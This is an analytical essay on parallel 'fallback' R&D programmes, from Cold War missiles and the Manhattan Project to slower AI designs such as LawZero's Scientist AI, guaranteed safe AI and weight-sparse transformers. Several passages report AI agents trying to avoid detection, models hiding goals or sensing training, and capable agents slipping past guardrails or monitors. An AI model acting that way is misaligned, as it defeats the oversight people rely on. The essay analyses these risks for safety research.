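Scherer, then studying weapons programmes at Harvard, disagreed with parts of this in a comment printed with Klein's paper. In his data, developers learned early whether a design was technically feasible and roughly how well it would perform. Their predictions of time and cost improved gradually. But they usually didn't learn much about a design's reliability, running costs or military usefulness until late in the programme. A short trial could therefore show that a missile would fly but leave its reliability unknown.

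Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, also found fairly slow learning. A slow rate of learning explained the choices and outcomes in 21 actual projects better than a fast one. This weakens the case for running several designs briefly, though it doesn't rule out running two of them for longer if the stakes are high enough.

Scherer also thought Klein was blaming technology for problems people had caused. By his estimate, less than 30% of the delays and cost changes came from technical difficulties that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. The rest came from causes such as optimistic sales pitches, changes of plan and slow decisions. One fighter had four different engines during its development, but everyone had known from the start that it might use any of them. If development is that predictable, a second design is less useful.

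Klein replied that he wanted much more evidence, and that problems which look foreseeable afterwards are little help to someone deciding beforehand. He seems right, because a planner still has to choose between two unreliable estimates, whether the errors come from technical problems or from salesmen's claims.

Scherer's warning about people is harder to answer. Very good engineers are scarce, and it may be better to have most of them work on one design than to spread them over several. Managers can also have too many options. Scherer had seen project groups break down because engineers produced alternatives faster than anyone could evaluate them. These problems wouldn't appear in a budget for the second programme, but they could slow the first.

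No simple rule settles all this. Abernathy and Rosenbloom studied real projects and simulated the manager's decision on a computer. They concluded that managers could collect the cost information they needed to choose between the two strategies, and ignoring that information seemed to be expensive.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known example of a second route that proved worthwhile is the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Nelson used it as an illustration in 1959, and Lenfle has since studied how its leaders managed their alternatives.

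They needed a material that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and there were two candidates. Uranium-235 was relatively well understood but made up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest was extremely difficult. Plutonium was easier to separate but almost completely unknown, since chemists had only discovered it in 1941.

In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, asked a group of scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an answer like 25% or 50%. They said they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

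The leaders decided to pursue both materials and several ways of producing them. In the spring of 1942, James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had written that the methods for separating uranium looked equally promising. He warned that if the project dropped some of them, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

They did the same with the design of the bomb. In the gun design, an explosive charge would fire one piece of material into another to start the chain reaction. Engineers had long experience with guns, so the Los Alamos laboratory made this design its first priority. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, also had a small group work on implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core would crush it. This was the backup in case the gun didn't work with plutonium.

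In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, made by a different process. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the chain reaction would begin before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July it was clear that this design would never work with plutonium. The project still had a design for a uranium bomb, but the uranium plants were badly behind schedule and there wasn't enough uranium to build one.

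Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. He could do this because the backup group had already made important progress, but he was still careful about abandoning the plutonium gun. He told Groves that they should wind down work on it so that, for a month, they could go back without losing more than another month. A year later, on 16 July 1945, the project successfully tested an implosion bomb.

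The backup saved the plutonium route. The United States would probably have had one working design without it, since the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was a gun-type uranium weapon, but nobody could have counted on that in July 1944.

Implosion also protected against only one kind of failure, and would have been no use if plutonium itself had proved unsuitable. The uranium programme covered that possibility, but had its own production problems. The project was well protected because its alternatives differed in both bomb design and fissile material.

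Lenfle's main point is that the leaders combined rival methods instead of only choosing a winner. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, a uranium enrichment method they had rejected at the start. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was enough for a first step. By the spring of 1945 the engineers had arranged three rival methods in a sequence, with the output of each plant going into the next. This was fairly easy because all three produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment.

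The Manhattan Project had unusually favourable circumstances. Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole programme, had nearly unlimited resources, and could move people from one approach to another within days. The urgency of the war was the main reason to run everything in parallel. Economists have used the project as an example because it succeeded, so we can't infer from it how often second routes pay off. Scherer notes that nobody has systematic evidence even on how often organisations use them.

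The first ballistic missile projects also combined trial and error with parallel trials, according to a paper quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). Brady, Davies and Nightingale (2012), in *Dealing with uncertainty in complex projects*, think Klein and Meckling's ideas are still relevant to complex projects, though managers and scholars had long overlooked them.

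### What a fallback is worth

The considerations so far fit into a simple formula. The value of a fallback programme is

p × q × s × L − c

where

- p is the chance that the first path turns out to be unacceptable
- q is the chance that, if so, the fallback is ready and sound
- s is the chance that, if both of these are true, people actually switch to it
- L is the loss that switching would avoid
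- c is the cost of the fallback, including the time of the people who work on it

The numbers in this example are invented and don't estimate anything about real missiles or AI. Suppose the first path has a 30% chance of being unacceptable, which would cause a loss of 100 (in billions of dollars, say), and the fallback costs 5.

| | p | q | s | L | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback probably ready, and people switch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 13 |
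| Fallback probably not ready | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Probably not ready, and people may not switch | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | −2 |

The danger from the first path is the same in every row, so a serious danger isn't enough to justify a fallback. With these numbers, q times s has to be more than about 0.17 for the fallback to be worth having.

The value of q is easy to overestimate, because whatever makes the first programme fail may also make the fallback fail. Wilson expected Titan to fail if Atlas did, which amounts to setting q close to zero. For Oppenheimer's implosion group, s was close to one, since he could order the switch himself.

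The formula leaves out the benefits the second programme brings even if nobody switches to it. For example, Navaho's engines helped Atlas, and competition from a second team can make the first team work harder. One can treat these benefits as reducing c.

The larger omission is what else the money could do. If L is the loss of most of what people value, as some people fear with AI, then almost any fallback or other safety measure has a positive value, even one that is very unlikely to work. Suppose spending the same 5 on the safety of the first path would cut p from 0.3 to 0.2. That would avoid an expected loss of 10, for a net value of 5, which is worse than the fallback in the first row of the table and better than the one in the second. Much of the disagreement about slower AI is over comparisons like this, and nobody has reliable numbers for them.

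### Insuring against failure and insuring against danger

Titan insured the Air Force against a missile that didn't work, whereas a slower AI programme would mainly insure against a system that works but that people can't control. The same formula applies, but most of its terms are less favourable for AI.

A missile that doesn't work is hard to overlook, and a laboratory measurement revealed the problem with the plutonium gun before anyone had built the bomb. But an AI system that people can't control might do well on every test they give it. If Bengio is right that training can reward a model for withholding information, some failures of control would be hard to see. The agents that tried to avoid detection in the summer of 2026 were caught, but nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed.

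People can only switch if they know there is a reason to. If they would notice the problem only half the time, s can't be more than 0.5, and the value of the fallback in the first row of the table drops from 13 to 4.

Hidden problems also make it less useful to try several designs briefly and choose the best. Scherer found that developers learned early whether a weapon could do its job, but late whether it was reliable. Whether people can control an AI system seems more like a question of reliability. Tests of a small, early version are cheap and could catch some problems, and a design that misbehaves at that stage is a poor candidate for scaling up. Developers would learn much less from a test that found no problems, since a small model may just not be capable enough to cause trouble.

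After a failed missile test, the Air Force could find the fault and try again, but some harm from AI might be impossible to undo. L is only the loss that switching can still prevent, so if half the damage has already happened, the value in the first row again falls from 13 to 4. If all of it has happened, the fallback is worth nothing. A switching trigger for AI would therefore have to come before the disaster, when the evidence is likely to be disputed.

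Even a fallback that is ready in time doesn't make the first system any safer. If Atlas had failed, the Air Force could have left it on the ground while crews moved over to Titan. But an AI system that people can't control is still dangerous even if a safer one exists. Someone has to shut it down or restrict it, and everyone else who runs a similar system has to do the same.

In the Manhattan Project, one organisation could redirect the entire effort, and Oppenheimer reorganised one laboratory in two weeks. Nobody has similar authority over all the leading AI companies. Ord (2022) cautions against using the atomic bomb as a guide to later world-changing technologies, partly because these may involve many companies rather than competing national programmes.

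Titan could do the job Atlas was built for, as Abernathy and Rosenbloom's definition of a parallel strategy requires, but a slower AI system might do only part of what people want from a fast one. In that case, switching would mean giving something up, perhaps permanently.

If a missile fails, people have to build another to have one that works, but if an AI system is dangerous, they can avoid the danger by stopping it, even without a replacement. The strongest reason to have a replacement is that it makes stopping less disruptive. A government or company that depends on AI for its daily work will find it much easier to turn off a dangerous system if a safer one can do most of the same work.

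For AI, then, s should include only the added chance that people stop the dangerous system because the fallback exists. Suppose there is a 40% chance that they would stop it anyway, and a 60% chance if a sound replacement is ready. The fallback adds only 20 percentage points. With the other numbers from the first row of the table, it avoids an expected loss of 3.6 and costs 5. To be worth its cost, it would have to make up the remaining 1.4 through useful work after the switch, which a plain shutdown would not provide.

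## Slower AI programmes offered as an alternative

Nobody has yet built a slower AI system that could take over most of the work of a fast one. Three research efforts come closest. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is designing a predictor with no goals of its own. Researchers working on what they call guaranteed safe AI want mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. A team at OpenAI has trained small language models whose workings people can trace.

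None of these groups describes its work as a fallback programme, so anyone who wanted a fallback would have to adapt one of these projects. LawZero wants to start with a guardrail for the leading companies' systems and might build a rival model later. Guaranteed safe AI is a standard of proof that any powerful system would have to meet. OpenAI's readable models are mainly a research tool.

### Scientist AI

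Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. He blames the misbehaviour of current agents on training them to imitate people and win their approval, and his proposed design, Scientist AI, avoids such training. Its central component is a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and gives the probability that it is true. For example, it might give 0.05 for "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", a statement from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. An ordinary language model instead calculates the probability of each possible next word in a text.

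*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail. It distinguishes predicting what agents will do from being an agent. A good predictor could forecast how a swindler would behave, or how the public would react to its own forecast, without choosing its answers to influence what happens.

Before training, software would sort the training text into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of running computer code and proven theorems would count as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without presenting the claim itself as a fact. Bengio and colleagues call this sorting contextualization and intend it to make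 the network explain what people write instead of imitating it.

Users want to know about the world, not just who said what, so whenever a record contains a claim, training also has to include the question of whether the claim is true. The network isn't given the answer and has to estimate it from how well it would explain the rest of the data. For instance, if a drug lowers blood pressure, that one fact helps to explain trial results, doctors' notes and patients' comments. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable.

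The ideal that training aims for is the Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, P₀, which gives every possible account of the world some probability, with more for the simpler ones. One then updates it on the dataset D. The ideal probability of a statement y in a context x is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for statements about the whole world, so the network learns an approximation. Its training loss measures how far its answers are from the posterior and reaches zero only when they all match it. Bengio and colleagues call matching answers honest, meaning that they depend on the prior and the data and not on the effect an answer would have, though an honest answer can still be wrong.

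The Predictor can answer a question directly or work through intermediate statements, which a second component called the Explainer proposes. Suppose the question is whether a news report is correct. The Predictor might give a 60% chance that the source is careful, a 90% chance that the report is correct if the source is careful, and a 40% chance that it is correct otherwise. These estimates imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%. If the Predictor gives 80% when asked directly, its estimates contradict each other, and training penalises the contradiction. People can also read the intermediate statements, which would make the system easier to inspect.

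Some models on the fast path are already nearly consistent in this way without special training. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) put the same 1,590 prompts to seven models and compared each model's direct answers with those implied by its own intermediate estimates. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent and remained so when Potash reworded the questions. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate.

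Ordinary training seems to produce a good deal of consistency by itself, which weakens one reason for building a new kind of predictor. But consistency is little evidence of whether a model has hidden goals, since a model could give perfectly consistent answers and still slant all of them to please the user.

### Training without rewards for results

The safety case depends mainly on a training rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Training may not reward or select a version of the network because of what happens after people use its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict how the team will do. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A network could learn something similar if developers trained it on how its published forecasts turned out.

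Under the rule, developers train on a fixed dataset. They can't choose between two saved versions of the network by checking which one forecast better after release. They may record what happened, but they may use the record only as new data for a later training run. The rule excludes the reinforcement learning that companies use to teach agents to act. The Predictor would still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers.

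The formal version of the rule uses symmetry. If relabelling future events leaves the past and the prior unchanged, as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss does, training has to treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike. It therefore can't favour one of two futures that were equally likely.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case where a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A predictor with the right symmetry can't push the number toward 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour would push it toward −5. But it can push the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry removes much of the scope for steering but not all of it.

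A separate program, the scaffold, controls which answers are released. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and it withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

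The scaffold measures the difference in log-odds, so changes in small risks still count. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%.

The same check could screen other AI systems' actions. For example, a scaffold could let an ordinary agent propose actions and use the Predictor to block the risky ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the combined system might be an agent even though the Predictor isn't.

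### What the safety theorem covers

The paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. The paper considers harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. The predictor would usually have to judge many risky answers safe, in a pattern that led to the same harm.

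Bengio and colleagues divide all possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss. They then prove that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts
- C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band

Suppose, using invented numbers, at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by no more than 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a thousand. The limit applies throughout training because a network might pass through a dangerous stage on its way to a harmless one.

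The proof averages over the bands and takes only a few lines. The argument depends almost entirely on whether R and C really are small.

The argument about R is that harmful errors would have to occur together, which rarely happens by chance. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments about each user, and that 1% of predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10000, or one in 10^20000.

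Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the 1% is only for illustration. But independence is what makes the number so tiny, and it is also what made Nelson's second prototype worth building. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding like this would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare because it would clash with other things the network had learned. That seems plausible where there is plenty of relevant data and less so where there isn't.

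They argue that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the results of its answers. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance if they were easier for the optimiser to find. They suggest checking whether anything the training process can detect about a network also predicts whether it is dangerous.

The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior, which may differ from what would really happen. If the data contained no evidence that an answer was harmful, even a perfect Predictor would release it. The safety case must therefore also assume that the ideal Predictor with its guardrail would be safe over a whole series of answers, because many slightly risky answers could add up to a serious risk.

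Someone also has to define the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think the guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors within one band, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

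The safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. The omission of agents matters most for a fallback, because a replacement for the fast path would have to do the work that agents do.

### Hidden knowledge and other objections

The main technical objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has worked out internally. Researchers call the task of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Training might produce a network that nearly always gives sensible explanations but contains a process that distorts a few safety judgments to serve a goal.

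Bengio and colleagues reply that the probabilities of the intermediate statements feed into the final answer, so the statements are not just commentary. To misrepresent a dangerous action as safe, the network would need mutually consistent estimates that still led to the wrong conclusion, and training penalises the inconsistencies this would tend to create. A hidden goal would therefore have to show up in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare.

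They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since a network could have knowledge it can't put into words. The reply also depends on R and C being small, so someone who doubts the theorem's assumptions has little reason to accept the reply.

Another doubt is how much data and computing power the Predictor would need to be accurate. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the paper and concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports the narrower claim that the same training objective favours both. Its arguments for accuracy assume enough data and computing power, and nobody has shown how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle match a language model's predictive ability with the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested this.

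LawZero also doesn't intend to start from an existing language model, because all of the Predictor's training data has to be contextualized. It would therefore have to train a large network from scratch, although it could learn something from experiments that retrain existing models.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument, but no working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it gives requirements for the contextualization software instead of a finished algorithm.

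The experiments on LawZero's *Research* page are on existing language models. In one study, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters while the models read certain sentences. The models could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. This matters for testing any AI system, but the study didn't test the Predictor.

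Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, described LawZero as an organisation of about 40 people that hadn't decided what its product would be. Catherine Saine, a vice-president, said the immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to existing models. LawZero might later help companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, build its methods into their own models. "Maybe at the end", she added, it would have a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

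Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, said the staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. That product is a guardrail, which works alongside the fast path and can't take over from it. Under LawZero's current plan, only the final step, which is uncertain, would produce anything like a replacement.

The organisation now has much more money to attempt it. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that the Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) said was for developing a fundamentally new form of AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) adds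 that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Tests can show only that a system behaved well in the situations people tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger evidence for powerful systems. It notes that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and argues that AI should meet standards at least as strict once it becomes as dangerous. Beyond some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe.

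Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres, and a controller checks the level once a minute and opens a drain if there are 90 litres or more. According to the world model, at most 5 litres flow in each minute and the open drain removes 15. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The proof is that if the level is below 90 litres at one check, it will be below 95 at the next, and once the drain is open the level falls.

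For an advanced AI system, all three parts would be vastly more complicated, and the proof might only show that the chance of harm stays below some figure. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. An AI system that nobody trusts could therefore design a controller and write the proof, and a small program that people understand well could check it. People could then limit what the AI can do without having to understand how it came up with the design, so this approach offers more control but not necessarily more inspection.

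The obvious objection is that the proof guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. If 12 litres can flow into the tank in a minute, the level can go from just under 90 to almost 102 between checks, and the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. An accurate model is also harder to build for an AI agent that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice than for a water tank, because the agent affects people, and nobody has equations that reliably predict what people will do.

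One reply is to make the world model pessimistic. An engineer who isn't sure about the inflow can assume 12 litres a minute and open the drain at 80, which keeps the level below 92, but the tank then holds less water in normal use. A cautious model of human behaviour would similarly restrict an AI agent, perhaps so much that it was no longer useful. Another reply is to start with systems people can already describe precisely, such as software and computer chips. This makes proofs more realistic but leaves out much of what people use general agents for.

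Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have no such guarantees. They propose making such guarantees a condition for using powerful AI and, in high-risk settings, replacing systems that can't meet it, rather than keeping a guaranteed safe system in reserve.

### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate that frontier AI could be economically valuable in business and in safety-critical settings. So from the start, the programme aimed to use the fast path's models safely.

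One branch of the work, Technical Area 1, was to produce the mathematical languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another, Technical Area 2, was to develop the machine learning that would use them, and ARIA planned to fund a dedicated team for this in its second phase.

ARIA dropped that plan in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he had come to think ARIA would probably not choose any of the applicants. He said a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than at the outset "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He based this expectation on how well the last four or five frontier models had done on long software tasks. When he mentioned his doubts to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

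The programme has continued in 2026 under Nora Ammann, previously its technical specialist. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a larger Technical Area 1, intended to turn its tools into open infrastructure. ARIA also wants to move toward applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers in these fields already have fairly exact descriptions of how things should work, so the choice partly avoids the objection about world models.

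ARIA's decision is an example of the fast path overtaking part of a slower programme before the work had properly begun. It was also a reasonable way to save money. If the leading companies were going to develop the capabilities anyway, a small public programme could add more by building tools to check the results. But the programme then depends on the companies' models, so it can't serve as an independent replacement for them.

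### Models that people can read

Scientist AI would let people read the statements behind an answer, and guaranteed safe AI would let them check a proof about a system's behaviour. OpenAI's researchers have tried to make the neural network itself readable.

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. An ordinary, dense transformer uses nearly all its weights, and a single weight can play different roles in many unrelated computations, so it is hard to tell which weights produce a particular behaviour.

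Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights were zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight of zero is the same as no connection, so the network has to do each simple job with a small number of parts, and people can follow the links between them.

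The researchers then looked for the circuit for each of several simple tasks, which is the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double, and a person can check every step of the circuit that does this. An early layer detects the quotation mark and identifies its kind. A later layer copies that information from the opening mark to the end of the text, and the model then produces the matching mark.

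On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When Gao and colleagues switched off the parts in each circuit and left the rest of the network running, the model did much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. But more accurate circuits needed more connections, so a short explanation is usually approximate.

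Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. A model that would normally cost $1 million to train would therefore cost at least $100 million if it were sparse. Modern chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so they save little time when most of the numbers are zero.

Making a model of a given size sparser makes it less capable. Larger models offer a better compromise between capability and readability. But the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the leading companies' models have many billions.

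A fallback built this way would be far too expensive and weak, and Gao and colleagues don't propose one. They use sparse models to study how language models work. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. If this works, people could use the readable sparse model to explain parts of the dense model in use. The early results are encouraging but fall far short of explaining a whole frontier model. Used this way, the method would help people inspect the fast path.

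Some researchers doubt that looking for circuits is worthwhile. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which presents another way to find them, cites a 2025 commentary in which Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott call the search misguided. They argue that large networks are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can understand. Finding a circuit for quotation marks doesn't really answer this objection, because the researchers chose a task that was likely to have a simple solution.

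*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) partly answers this question by examining individual weights instead of selected tasks. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models were interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models. The comparison included Pythia-70m, a small dense model, and one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained to write code.

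This is closer to finding Navaho's backwards gyroscope. But researchers could know what each weight does without knowing what millions of them will do together. The behaviours that worry people may also appear only in models much larger than anyone can currently train in this way.

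## The case against: a fallback that costs time and is overtaken

A slower AI programme might finish too late, draw good people away from making the fast path safe, or cause a careful company to lose its lead. Its discoveries might speed up development of the systems it was meant to replace, and its existence might make people more willing to take risks. Lateness is the hardest of these objections to answer. The objection that a fallback delays progress is weaker, because a programme can run beside the fast path without slowing it.

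### Arriving too late

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio about Scientist AI in April 2026. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, from 80000_Hours (2026), summarises the critics' argument that frontier AI advances so fast, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI might arrive "too late to matter". By then LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, and Bengio expected a full-size model to cost billions.

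The models that the fallback has to match will also keep improving. If LawZero took three years to match the best models of 2026, users would compare its system with models three years newer. A guardrail could also fall behind the agent it checks. Bengio himself told 80,000 Hours that an agent much smarter than a separately trained guardrail could find actions the guardrail wrongly rates as safe.

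His answer is partly technical. Scientist AI changes the training objective and how the data is presented, but it can use the same kinds of neural network, the same raw text and most of the same engineering as current models, so improvements made on the fast path would carry over. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also wants to retrain a larger existing model, which would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. Good results might then persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-size version.

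This makes catching up more plausible, but it depends on someone else deciding to pay, and the quickest route gives up the main selling point. A fallback would also need the version that can act as an agent, which Bengio said "might take more years than months".

He himself asked what would happen if it didn't come fast enough. He replied that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him, so it would be irrational not to try. But that reasoning makes almost any safety project look worthwhile, including ones that compete with LawZero for the same people. His better reply is that the companies mostly rely on patching and monitoring their current systems, and a sufficiently capable AI might learn to evade all of these measures. It makes sense to put some money into a method that doesn't depend on them.

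A late programme can still be useful. In February 1958 the chemist George Kistiakowsky, a science adviser to Eisenhower, told the president that Titan would be better than Atlas but was 18 months to two years behind it. He also suggested ending Atlas after eighty missiles, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Titan could be worth having after that because the Air Force would need missiles for years.

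The same could be true of AI if the danger built up gradually. A fallback that arrived in 2031 could still replace systems that would otherwise have caused harm in 2035, even if newer models were more capable by then. But it would be too late if people had permanently lost control of the fast path in 2029.

### Taking people from the main effort

At the end of 1955, the Air Force began developing Thor and the Army began developing Jupiter, both ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. They carried the same warhead and used the same North American rocket engine. The Air Force had to give the Army half of the engines it had planned to use for missiles of this range, so Jupiter took scarce engines directly from Thor.

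Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the two missiles were technically almost identical. The main extra expense of Jupiter was getting the car maker Chrysler ready to produce it. York said that, apart from money, having two missiles mainly used up "talent and decision energy". He was referring to the Air Force's preparations to use them, which required separate training and handling, rather than to their design. Scherer's warning about scarce engineers and overloaded managers suggests that the point applies to development too.

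Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* (1957), a fiercely partisan attack on the Army's programme, sensibly argued that the government should run two programmes if each could make a significant and timely contribution of its own, and otherwise drop one and free its scientists and engineers for other work. The magazine expected Jupiter to end up much like Thor but arrive later.

It also reported that the Defense Department had, in effect, decided to abandon Jupiter. Yet eight months later Eisenhower's advisers were still discussing producing the missile. Eisenhower told them that personal feelings over the missile programme had become so intense that changes were extremely difficult. A second programme gains defenders, and the original budget does not include the effort needed to end it.

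The leading AI companies have the same shortage. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, pointed out that a company moving 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed. Bengio thought the companies were limited more by attention than by money, because competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already do.

Unlike Scientist AI and current agents, though, Thor and Jupiter were very similar, which is why having both was wasteful. The magazine approved of Titan because it offered a competitive alternative to Atlas. Scientist AI has a different training objective from current agents, so it could protect against problems that more work on those agents wouldn't solve. But it would still need many of the same people, since LawZero wants to hire researchers and engineers who can train large networks.

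Putting everyone to work on the safety of the fast path also has limits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main version of the model, the race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5% to 25% lowers this to about 54%, whereas a common rule that slows them all down lowers it to about 4%.

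The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, so these figures aren't forecasts. They illustrate how extra safety work could achieve less than hoped if the race left too little time to learn from it. That is an argument for slowing the race, but it doesn't by itself favour a second programme.

### Losing the race

If a careful developer slows down, a less careful one may get to powerful AI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model with the following assumptions:

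- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

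Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

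s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader's safety then depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e

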